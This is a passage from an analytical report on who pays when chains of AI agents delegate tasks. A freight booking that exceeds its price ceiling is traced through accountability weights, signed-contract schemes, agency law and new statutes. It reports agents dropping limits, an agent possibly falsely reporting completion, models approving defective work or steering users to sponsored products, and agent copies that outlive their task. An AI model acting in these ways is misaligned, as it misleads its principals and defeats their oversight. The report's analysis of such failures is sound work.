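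They also want the agents themselves to be less compliant. An agent should notice when a request breaks no rule but is too ambiguous to carry out, and question the sender. C should have done this when it received a freight order with no price limit. This is the right behaviour, but the proposal includes no tested way of producing it.

Because the manufacturer can't easily watch C, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A then checks whether B monitors well, perhaps by relying on an outside auditor's certificate. Their sample report contains a completion notice, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. It would not show that a price ceiling was missing, so B would also have to report the limits it gave C.

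### Accountability weights

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) gives each handover a "delegation degree" between 0 and 1. At 0 the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. A learned network is supposed to lower the degree as the risk rises. In the hospital version, a degree above 0.70 counts as unsafe when the patient is severely ill.

The degrees also determine how accountability divides after a failure. In a chain of *k* sub-agents with degrees *α*₁ to *α*ₖ, the weights are:

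- *w*ⱼ = *α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ⱼ × (1 − *α*ⱼ₊₁) for every sub-agent except the last
- *w*ₖ = *α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₖ for the last

Each agent receives a share of the authority, keeps part of it and passes on the rest. Suppose A delegates to B with a degree of 0.9, B to C with 0.8, and C to D with 0.5:

- B: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18
- C: 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36
- D: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

These weights add up to 0.9, although Sun's lemma states that they always sum to 1. The terms cancel to leave the first degree, *α*₁, but the published proof has 1 instead. The lemma is easy to repair by including A, which kept 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for itself.

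Sun also derives a ceiling on any one agent's weight, 1 − (1 − *ᾱ*)ᵏ, where *ᾱ* is the highest degree in the chain. Here the ceiling is 0.999, which is correct but nearly useless, because the weights sum to *α*₁ and so none can exceed 0.9. The ceiling also gets closer to 1 as the chain grows, so it is least informative for the longest chains.

The larger problem appears when the weights divide the $4,000. The last two columns show what happens if B passes everything on to C.

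| Agent | Weight | Share of $4,000 | Weight if B passes everything on | Share of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $400 | 0.10 | $400 |
| B | 0.18 | $720 | 0 | $0 |
| C | 0.36 | $1,440 | 0.45 | $1,800 |
| D | 0.36 | $1,440 | 0.45 | $1,800 |

B lost the ceiling, yet it pays half as much as D, which followed the order it received. If B forwards the job without keeping any control, it becomes the "unthinking router" that worries Tomašev and colleagues, but it pays nothing. The formula also discourages supervision, because if B starts reviewing C's choices and B's degree of delegation falls from 1 to 0.8, its share of any loss rises from nothing to 18%.

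*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) distinguishes each party's contribution to an outcome from its responsibility for that outcome. A record of the run can help estimate the contributions, but deciding who bears responsibility is a separate step, and exact shares require weights that someone has set in advance.

The degrees are also hard to measure between companies. Sun describes partial delegation as a blend of the sub-agent's action and a standard one. That makes sense for an investment portfolio, which can be 80% one strategy and 20% another, but D can't make 80% of a booking. After a loss, the sourcing company would also have a strong incentive to claim that it had passed on all its authority. The weights may still be useful inside one company as a rough guide to which agents' decisions to review first, but they are a poor way to divide a loss between companies.

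### A signed contract for every hop

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan discuss an almost identical case, in which a carrier's agent commits to a port slot above the ceiling the customer set three links earlier. The venue provides the slot exactly as agreed, so an ordinary payment dispute, which requires a seller that failed to deliver, offers no remedy.

In RAILS, every sub-delegation creates a new "Obligation Object", a document that both sides sign before work starts. It lists the task, the limits, any prohibited actions, the evidence that will count, and the financial consequences of failure. Each contract later gets its own verdict. If the companies had used these contracts for the freight order, what each company owed would depend on which of the four explanations for the $14,000 booking was correct.

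| What happened to the ceiling | Whose contracts were broken | Who ends up paying the extra $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A put it in a note outside the contract | Nobody's | Manufacturer |
| B left it out of its contract with C | B's | Sourcing company |
| C treated it as a target and didn't bind D to it | B's and C's | Freight broker |
| D agreed to it and booked at $14,000 anyway | B's, C's and D's | Shipping line |

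The last column assumes that each company recovers its loss from the next one. Tomašev and colleagues describe liability the same way. The manufacturer claims from the sourcing company, which can't excuse itself by blaming the broker but can claim from the broker in turn. The loss ends up with the company that promised its customer a ceiling without getting the same promise from its supplier, or that broke its own promise.

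This is a much better result than the weights produce, because the company that made the mistake pays for it. It also gives every company a reason to copy the limits into its next contract. But in the second row, the broker pays nothing for C's failure to ask about a price limit, because no contract required that. If the manufacturer wants brokers to question orders with no price limit, the broker's contract has to require it.

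De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave the assignment of fault along a chain to future work. Separate verdicts work well for a price ceiling because a booking either exceeds it or doesn't. They help less if C gives D the wrong container size and D also sails late, because both mistakes contribute to one loss. If A writes the wrong port into the original contract, the manufacturer still pays even if every later agent performs perfectly.

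RAILS also keeps a "Clearing Passport" for each agent, a record of its past verdicts. An agent that delegates gets marks for its own work and for whom it hired, on what terms, and what standard of evidence it demanded. After the freight booking, B's record would show that it had hired a broker without setting a ceiling. Later customers could refuse to use B or demand more security from it. This is sensible because a company that chooses its suppliers carelessly may be lucky for a long time before it causes a loss.

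De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan warn, however, that a bad record in a Passport may become an unfair label for an agent that has since improved. They leave it to marketplaces to provide a way of correcting such records.

### Companies that can't pay

A promise to cover a $4,000 loss is worth little if the company making it has only $500. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that an agent put up a deposit before it starts a task. The system treats the task as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period. If the customer discovers a mistake after that, only the agent's reputation suffers. A panel of human experts or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't resolve.

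To make a challenge, the customer must post a bond as large as the deposit. This discourages false complaints, but it also means that the manufacturer, already short $4,000, may have to find another $4,000 before anyone will hear its case. A large company could do this more easily than a small one.

RAILS sets the deposit according to the risk of the task, from nothing to full cover, and has an outside payment service hold it. In one example, a coding agent deposits $500 for a $1,500 job. It fixes the bug but adds a software package that the contract prohibits, so RAILS withholds $200 of the fee. A deposit of one-third of the fee is reasonable there, but one-third of the sourcing company's $300 fee would be $100, far too little to cover a $4,000 loss.

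Full cover, by contrast, would tie up too much money. If B, C and D each deposited the full $10,000 freight budget, a single order would lock up $30,000. At 10% annual interest, that would cost about $250 over 30 days, which is most of the sourcing company's fee. The deposits should probably cover the likely overspend, not the whole budget. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan do not prove that RAILS would set deposits at the right level, and they say this needs testing.

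The developer of the model behind B may be the company best able to pay. None of the three designs makes it contribute, although RAILS would publish reliability ratings of models. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) singles out model developers when describing the remaining gaps in legal liability.

### Escaping by adding a hop

If responsibility is divided by these weights, the sourcing company can avoid its share by inserting another agent below its own. Suppose it creates a new company with an agent, E, and B passes everything to E, which then delegates to C as B did before. B's weight of 0.18 moves to E, and the other weights stay the same. The manufacturer's $720 claim is now against a company that may own nothing.

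The same trick fails against a firebreak, because the party that accepted liability is responsible for everything downstream, including E. It also fails against RAILS, because B's contract with the manufacturer stays in force no matter how many contracts follow it.

The sourcing company, B, could still put the new company, E, above itself in the chain. E would sign the contract with the manufacturer, accept full liability and then hire B. The contract would give the manufacturer the same protection as before, but the company promising it would have no money. Neither a firebreak nor a signed contract prevents this without a deposit, an insurer or a guarantee from B.

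Reputation alone won't stop it either, because E has no history to damage. Tomašev and colleagues list a version of this as a security threat, in which one attacker creates many agents that seem unrelated. RAILS considers an agent's history when setting the deposit, so a marketplace could demand larger deposits from newcomers. Honest new companies would then find it harder to get work, much as small banks with good controls lose correspondents that can't afford to check them.

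### A named human owner

A company could instead name one person who answers for each agent. According to SmarterArticles, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 AI experts in September 2026, and 72% of them agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. The accompanying article recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and sharing responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents and the people who define the agents' tasks.

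SmarterArticles replies that it is much easier to name someone than to divide responsibility fairly. A court, regulator or newspaper will look for the named person first, and that person may be an employee who approved a system they didn't design, couldn't fully inspect and had little power to stop. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

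There is some evidence that people answer for decisions they don't control. Researchers interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI at work. In one arrangement, the AI approved or refused a loan and an employee had to explain the result to the customer. Some employees could neither change the decision nor fully explain it. The researchers chose the small sample for contrast, not representativeness, and didn't interview managers or customers. The study covered single decisions, not chains of agents, and it doesn't establish that employers punish such workers when the AI is wrong.

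The objection is strongest against a firebreak that relies on human approval. If the manufacturer's manager sees only "approve supplier C?" among 120 requests that day, clicking "approve" shifts the blame to the manager without adding real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people in a chain merely to absorb liability. The manager should at least see the price, the carrier and that the booking is irrevocable, and be able to refuse without justifying the delay.

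Naming an owner is still useful if the owner's job is to answer questions and stop the agent, as long as the employer still pays for any losses. A $4,000 overspend is a small loss for a manufacturer but could be a month's wages for the manager.

### What companies have tried

The liability firebreak is still a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment with it. Sun plans tests with hospital, stock-market and classroom data but had not run them when the paper appeared. One test would generate 10,000 random chains to check the ceiling on the weights, which would confirm some algebra but not show whether the weights divide responsibility fairly.

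RAILS has been tested more, though only on artificial cases. In June 2026, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan gave nine AI models reports from agents that claimed to have finished a job. When a report contained only the agent's own word, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. In 30 pairs of reports that were identical except for whether the work was sound, no model approved the honest report more often than the false one, and the more cautious models refused more of both.

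RAILS approved none of the defective work, because it ignores any verdict that relies on evidence weaker than the contract requires. This helps guard against C falsely reporting "booked within budget", but it also blocks a lot of good work. In a simulation with jobs worth $1 to $100,000, a strict standard of evidence let nothing through, while a standard that was looser for small jobs let 40.7% through. Another simulation, of about 1.23 million events under attack, produced no payments on evidence below the required standard, but this mainly confirms that the software follows its own rules.

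None of these tests measured whether RAILS correctly divides a loss among several companies. According to de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, only the reliability score and the clearing decision are in use so far. The deposits, and the penalties that would be deducted from them, exist only in the specification, so the parts that would make the sourcing company pay are untested.

Some simpler arrangements are further along in development. The Agent Commerce Protocol, used in the Virtuals agent network, holds a payment until an evaluator has checked the work. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan object that the evaluator earns a fee and so isn't neutral, although any checking service has to earn money somehow. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines a certification standard for agents with audits and insurance. Insurance could compensate the manufacturer even if the sourcing company can't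 pay, but the insurer would first want to know whether B lost the ceiling or A never put it in the order.

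## What the law says when an agent appoints another

Few companies have signed liability firebreaks or RAILS contracts, so if the manufacturer sued over the $14,000 booking, a court would have to apply existing law. Much of that law developed for people who hire other people, and it includes a rule for agents who appoint agents. The rule works fairly well for the freight chain if the court treats each piece of software as the tool of the company that runs it. It is less clear who pays when the chain injures someone outside it.

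### Agents who appoint agents

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can make contracts that bind the principal, and owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience. These rules come mostly from state court decisions, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, condensed into a "restatement". The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) isn't binding, but courts rely on it heavily.

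Section 3.15 covers the "subagent", a person whom an agent appoints to do something the agent has agreed to do for the principal. Suppose a sourcing company agrees to arrange freight on the manufacturer's behalf and appoints a broker:

- The sourcing company may appoint the broker only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so.
- It is responsible to the manufacturer for what the broker does.
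- The broker is an agent of both companies, not only of the one that appointed it.

The appointment can be valid even if the manufacturer never mentioned brokers. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take the action. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, so the assistant's authority depends on whether that choice was a reasonable reading of the instruction. Similarly, a sourcing company that has always used brokers can probably assume that its customer accepts them, unless the contract forbids subcontracting.

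An agent that appoints another is responsible for the appointed agent's conduct even if no contract says so. The sourcing company can't escape this responsibility by showing that it chose the broker carefully. But it can reduce its responsibility by contract, so a clause that caps its liability at a $300 fee may well be enforceable.

Some companies in a chain are suppliers rather than agents, because they sell on their own account and the customer has no right to control how they work. The shipping line is clearly a supplier. The sourcing company is probably an agent if it buys freight in the manufacturer's name for a fee, but probably a supplier if it resells freight at its own price. If it is a supplier, section 3.15 would not apply, and the manufacturer would have to rely on its contract.

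### Limits that the other side never hears about

An agent can sometimes bind a principal even when it exceeds its instructions. Under the rule of apparent authority, this happens when the other side reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The Duke law professor Deborah DeMott describes two contrasting cases in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*.

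In the first case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to hire singers for promotional recitals. The company had privately told the agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised a fixed fee, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company to that promise because the singers had no reason to suspect an unusual private limit.

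In the second, from 2006, a man bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued a company that had given the buyer an email address with its domain name. The court rejected the claim because an email address shows some connection with a company but not authority to buy railcars for it. The court pointed out that otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could sign the president's contracts.

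If B dropped the $10,000 ceiling, the shipping line never heard of the limit and was in much the same position as the singers. But the manufacturer never dealt with the shipping line, which therefore needs something from the manufacturer that it could reasonably rely on. The manufacturer's name in a message is probably too little, like the email address. An access token that names the manufacturer and permits "book-freight" without a price limit is much better evidence, at least if $14,000 was an ordinary price. If D saw the ceiling and booked anyway, the shipping line can hardly argue that it believed the booking was authorised.

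Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to put the ceiling in the credential. Keeping the manufacturer's name out of the chain wouldn't be a safe alternative, because under the Restatement a hidden principal can't rely on private limits on its agent's authority that the other side wouldn't have expected had it known about the principal. Revoking an agent's authority also doesn't automatically end its apparent authority, so the manufacturer could be bound by a token that still works after the manufacturer has withdrawn A's permission.

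### Choosing a contractor carelessly

Different rules apply when delegated work harms an outsider. An employer must pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, because it controls how they do that work. An independent contractor decides how to do the job, so the company that hires one generally doesn't have to pay for the contractor's negligence. For example, a shop that hires a removal firm isn't normally liable when the firm's driver hits a cyclist.

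This rule has several exceptions, and two matter here. A company is liable for its own carelessness if it chose a contractor that it should have known was unsafe. It also remains liable when a contractor fails in certain duties that the law does not let the company hand off, often because the work is unusually dangerous.

In May 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a case about careless selection in the freight business. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer in Illinois, and he sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had hired the carrier. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *U.S. Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of Negligent Hiring Freight Broker* (2026), federal regulators had given the carrier only a "conditional" safety rating and had found deficiencies in its driver qualifications, crash rate and maintenance. Montgomery argued that this should have warned Robinson.

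Two lower courts held that a federal transport law blocked the claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that states may allow such claims, but did not decide whether Robinson was careless. The decision affects nearly 28,000 brokers, who arrange about a third of American freight, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026). Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) reports that Justice Kavanaugh, in a concurring opinion, called the case close. A broker can still defend itself by showing that it vetted the carrier reasonably, or that its choice was not a sufficiently direct cause of the crash.

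The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to document their vetting and "ask hard questions". But Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty of overseeing a carrier without controlling its operations. If a broker tells drivers when to stop and which road to take, a court may decide that it controls their work and make it pay for their mistakes. The operator of an AI agent that sends another company's agent detailed instructions at every step might run the same risk.

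### Software as a tool

The Restatement allows any "person", including a company but not a computer program, to act as an agent. DeMott explains that a program can't be a principal or an agent because it can't hold rights or owe duties. In law it is the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that in most countries, too, only a legal person can be liable.

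DeMott wrote long before language models, but has since reached the same conclusion about agentic AI, in a comment quoted by the advocacy group Better Markets. An employer may avoid liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" of their own. On this view, a program can't go on a frolic, so its user bears the consequences of a malfunction even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it.

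Each hop in the freight chain therefore becomes a relationship between operators.

| Hop | Parties in law | Likely relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to A | Manufacturer only | None, because A is the manufacturer's own tool |
| A to B | Manufacturer and sourcing company | Principal and agent, or customer and supplier |
| B to C | Sourcing company and freight broker | Agent and subagent, or customer and contractor |
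| C to D | Broker and shipping line | Buyer and seller of freight, with the broker perhaps buying for the manufacturer |

When B picks C, the sourcing company has appointed the broker, even if none of its employees had heard of the broker. The company can't use the fact that its software made the choice as a defense. Nearly every American state has also adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed.

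An operator can add agents of its own without adding legal parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls agents that another agent creates "replicants", some of which may keep working after the original task ends. If B creates 50 of them to compare freight prices, the sourcing company is responsible for all 50. The practical problem, according to the paper, is that one person then has to supervise all of them.

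### Borrowing agency law for software

Some scholars want to use agency law for more than settling responsibility among operators. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents already offer frameworks for the problems AI agents raise. Lawyers and economists have long studied the problem facing a manufacturer that can't see what its agent is doing or whose interests the agent serves.

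Desai and Riedl doubt that courts should apply the rules for human agents directly to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering solutions. A human agent might exceed their authority and be sued later, but a program can often act only through another company's interface, and that company can block the act. They also want developers to train models on duties that current alignment methods neglect, such as loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and to have agents explain their actions both before and after taking them.

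*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that, under agency law, it matters whether a third party knows that a principal exists and can decide whether to deal with that principal. Computer scientists have mostly ignored this question, although it is very important to a shipping line that receives an order from C.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that the analogy encourages people to trust software as they would trust a lawyer or a broker. They have three main arguments:

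- Several companies shape one AI agent. The firm that trains the model, the firm that hosts it and the firm that builds the product all influence what it does, and the user can't observe most of this.
- The agent can't reliably perform an agent's duties. In one study they cite, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

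An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, describes the danger for users more fully. People may assume an agent owes them loyalty, but the provider's terms of service cap damages, require arbitration and rule out class actions. California licenses talent agencies and bars them from splitting fees with employers, but no comparable law protects people who use an AI agent to manage their email.

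These are good reasons not to expect loyalty from B, but much weaker reasons not to apply agency law to the sourcing company, which has money and a reputation and can be sued. *Agents Aren't Agents* comes close to accepting this. It rejects the idea that an AI agent could be the provider's subagent under section 3.15, because software can't be personally liable or put the principal's interests first. It concludes that the provider itself must be the agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

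The first argument remains a problem because the companies that shaped B may include a model developer that has no contract with the manufacturer. Agency law can deal with the sourcing company and the broker one link at a time, but it is little help against the companies that supplied the software behind each link.

### Who pays the extra $4,000

The manufacturer's best claim is against the sourcing company for breach of contract. If the ceiling was part of their agreement, the sourcing company broke its promise no matter which agent made the mistake. If the sourcing company was the manufacturer's agent, section 3.15 leads to the same result by making the company responsible for the broker. But if A put the ceiling in a note that B's software never reads, the manufacturer may have to argue that the note was part of the agreement.

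Suppose the shipping line can enforce the booking through apparent authority, and the contract caps the sourcing company's liability at its $300 fee. The manufacturer pays $14,000, recovers $300 and bears the remaining $3,700 of the overspend. The sub-agent rule determines who is responsible, but the cap has far more effect on how much the manufacturer ends up paying.

The manufacturer could try to avoid the cap by suing the broker directly. If the broker is a subagent, it owes duties to the manufacturer as well as to the sourcing company. The broker didn't knowingly exceed its authority, because it never received the ceiling. The manufacturer would have to show that a careful broker would have asked about price before making an irrevocable booking. Whether it can show this may depend on what brokers normally do.

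If the broker is only a contractor, an ordinary negligence claim is weak. American courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss, although they make exceptions for some professional and other special relationships. A product liability claim is weaker still, because product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property, and a $14,000 invoice is a purely financial loss.

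### An injured dockworker

Suppose the manufacturer's order also included a warning that the parts contain lithium batteries, and B left out the warning as well as the ceiling. The container catches fire and injures a dockworker, whose lost earnings and medical costs total $1 million.

The dockworker has no contract with any of the four companies, so the $300 cap doesn't apply. Negligence is now a realistic claim because the harm is physical. A court would ask whether the sourcing company was careless to let B rewrite orders without checking that they still included safety warnings, and whether the broker should have found out what was in the container. Both companies could be liable.

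The manufacturer has a better defence, since it gave the warning and hired an independent company. But the dockworker could argue that a company shipping dangerous goods can't delegate its duty to declare them. If the argument succeeds, the manufacturer must pay even if it wasn't careless. It could also be liable for careless selection if it knew that the sourcing company had lost warnings before.

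The dockworker might instead sue the company that developed B's software. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that American product liability law grew up around physical products and fits software awkwardly. Chains of agents add a further difficulty. The law on component parts assumes that somebody chose the parts and assembled them, as Anita Srinivasan wrote for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026. B selected C during the job, so it is unclear whether B's developer "assembled" a product containing software it had never seen.

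Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes sorting such cases by how the person and the AI interacted. Yao would apply the ordinary rules on defects and warnings if the person used the AI purely as a tool, and the rules for people who act in concert if the two planned the harmful act together. The third category is "autonomous drift", in which the AI takes a path that the person didn't choose. B's omission fits best there, because nobody at the manufacturer or the sourcing company decided to remove the warning. The scheme may help a court describe what happened between a user and an agent, but the dockworker's problem concerns what happened between companies.

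### Rulings so far

Courts have mostly treated AI as the tool of the company that used it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning agrees with DeMott's.

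In an American lawsuit, families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth wrongly denied care to elderly patients by using a model it knew had a 90% error rate. The allegations remain unproven, but according to Better Markets, the court let the case continue and ordered the company to disclose information about the algorithm. The disclosure order may be the more useful precedent for the manufacturer, because a lawsuit could force the sourcing company to hand over logs it would never share voluntarily.

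*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the question of delegation. Job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them, and they sued Workday as an agent of the employers that used it. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported this theory. In May 2025 the court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of rejected applicants over 40 nationwide, according to AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability*. *Agentic AI Liability* also says the case established that vendors can be directly liable, which is too strong for a case that had not reached a final judgment. Still, as the operator-based approach would suggest, the alleged agent is the company, not its software.

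None of these cases involved one AI agent hiring another. They make it hard for the sourcing company to blame B, but they don't settle how a court would divide a loss between the sourcing company and the broker.

### New statutes in California and Europe

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, or that somebody else was more at fault. In the dockworker's case, the sourcing company couldn't blame B's autonomy, but it and the broker could blame each other. Srinivasan is right that the statute doesn't specify which of several companies should pay.

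The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to the dockworker. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it explicitly treats software and AI as products, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. A maker is strictly liable for a defective product, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, which matters when the defendant holds all the logs. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

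The directive would not help with the $4,000. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It also covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act assigns responsibilities along the supply chain for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company takes on the duties of the system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The provider must also have written agreements requiring the suppliers of the system's tools and components to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

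Freight booking isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 25 would probably not apply to any company in the freight chain. It would matter more for a recruitment agent that hires another company's background-checking agent. But a written agreement is practical only if the provider knows its suppliers in advance, and it may not if the agent picks them while it works. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

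The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue, and that Congress is drafting bills. These doubts are a serious problem for a policy that relies on lawsuits, because courts need to know whom to hold liable.

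### Singapore's guidance

Singapore launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework aimed specifically at agentic systems. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and do, keep people accountable for them, and settle which responsibilities belong to outside suppliers.

The framework also contains a rule of thumb for delegation. A person who authorises an agent shouldn't be able to give it more permissions than they have, and the organisation should record the delegation. This is scope attenuation at the first hop. If the manufacturer's purchasing manager may spend only $10,000 on freight, A may spend no more than that. But the framework can't compel a foreign broker to apply the rule at later hops.

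### Who must check, and who must pay

These rules mix duties to check another company with duties to pay for harm.

| Rule | Duty to check | Duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent rule | No specific check | Appointing agent pays the principal for the subagent's failures |
| Careless selection | Hirer takes reasonable care in choosing a contractor | Hirer pays if its careless choice led to the injury |
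| Duties that can't be handed off | No specific check | Hirer pays even if it chose well |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Provider obtains information and access from suppliers | No compensation for victims |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No specific check | Maker of a defective product pays the injured person |
| AB 316 | None | No new duty, but one excuse fewer |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary checks on agents and suppliers | None |

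Only the rule on careless selection bases liability directly on a failure to check, and even under that rule, a company that checks poorly may owe nothing. For example, if a broker ignores a carrier's bad maintenance record and the driver crashes because of a sudden stroke, the broker's carelessness did not cause the injury. Under the subagent rule, by contrast, the sourcing company can owe $4,000 for a broker even if it checked that broker thoroughly.

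Each type of duty has a weakness. A company that must pay however careful it was has a reason to check, unless its liability is capped or it has no money, but the law doesn't specify what it should look for. A duty to take only reasonable care does set a standard, but a company may meet it by filling in forms. That standard is also uncertain for AI agents. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts judge a human broker against other competent brokers, and that no comparable professional standard exists for AI agents. Benchmark scores rank models but don't establish how careful an agent ought to be.

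A company could, however, be held to a higher standard in choosing contractors once software makes checking them easy. C could look up a carrier's safety rating before every booking at almost no cost. A broker whose agent never checked would struggle to persuade a jury that checking was too much trouble.

These rules generally do not require the manufacturer to check the broker, which is two steps down the chain. The law gives the manufacturer a claim against the sourcing company and leaves the sourcing company to check the broker.

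### How large is the gap?

Srinivasan argues that current frameworks assume one person directing one AI system from an identifiable developer. Chains of agents don't fit this assumption, because no human chose the particular combination. She finds it hard to apply the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongful acts, since nobody authorised the specific act.

This overstates the novelty. A manufacturer that hires a human sourcing company doesn't choose that company's broker either, and section 3.15 exists for such cases. The sourcing company authorised B to hire brokers when it set B up to do so, even if it had never heard of this one. The Belgian scholar Maarten Herbosch takes a similar view of tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his argument that tort law needs targeted refinements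 for AI, not an overhaul. He thinks the distinctive problems are limited to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. Better Markets expects courts to hold companies to something close to strict liability for their agents, and notes that joint liability already covers harm that several parties contributed to.

Srinivasan is more persuasive about evidence. The dockworker must show what each company contributed, which is impossible if nobody recorded the handover where the warning disappeared. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a standard way of identifying agents and a log of every handover that records each agent's instructions, output and developer. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has already published conventions for recording agents' actions that companies could build on.

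Third, she proposes a rule for dividing liability when agents from several developers combine without human authorisation, and offers three options for it. Suppose a court finds the sourcing company 60% at fault for the dockworker's $1 million loss and the broker 40%, but the sourcing company has only $100,000.

| Rule | What the dockworker can collect |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 from the sourcing company and $900,000 from the broker |
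| Proportional fault | $100,000 from the sourcing company and $400,000 from the broker |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | Up to $1 million from that developer, unless it proves that others were responsible |

Joint liability compensates the dockworker in full but makes the broker pay more than twice its share. Proportional fault is fairer to the broker but leaves the dockworker $500,000 short. Under the presumption, the dockworker would not have to trace the whole chain, but it is unclear whom the presumption would fall on. A might count as the orchestrating agent because it received the original order, although its developer had nothing to do with the lost warning. B also orchestrated everything after the second hop. A presumption against the operator that passed on an incomplete order would fit better, but identifying that operator would require the logs.

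Model developers, Rossini's main concern in *Just Security*, are harder to hold liable. In the United States, the dockworker would face the unsettled question of whether a model is a product. The EU directive should make it easier for injured people to claim against developers, because it also covers the makers of defective components. The manufacturer would still have no such claim for its $4,000.

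More liability could also make the evidence worse. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers under legal pressure may discard logs or split their systems across companies and countries. If a missing log makes a claim impossible to prove, the sourcing company has a reason to keep as few logs as it can. Courts can give the company a reason to keep its logs by presuming that any missing ones would have counted against it.

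## Which banking duties would work for a chain of agents

The law often makes a company pay for its contractor's failures without specifying what the company should have checked. Banking rules are much more specific, so they are worth trying out on the freight chain.

Writers on AI agents often borrow from banks' identity checks, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with correspondent banking. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* comes closest. It proposes identifying each agent, assessing its behaviour and data, and monitoring it continuously. Those steps cover the agent a bank deals with directly, not any agents behind it. The duty-by-duty comparison below is therefore original, and nobody has tested it in practice.

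The $14,000 booking had four possible explanations. The table shows whether each of six banking duties would have prevented it.

| Duty | B left out the ceiling | C treated it as a target | D ignored it | A put it in an unread note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the direct counterparty | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Require disclosure of sub-agents | No | No | No | No |
| Look for undisclosed sub-agents | No | No | No | No |
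| Pass identifying data and limits along | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer requests for information before booking | Yes | Only if A answers D directly | No | Yes |
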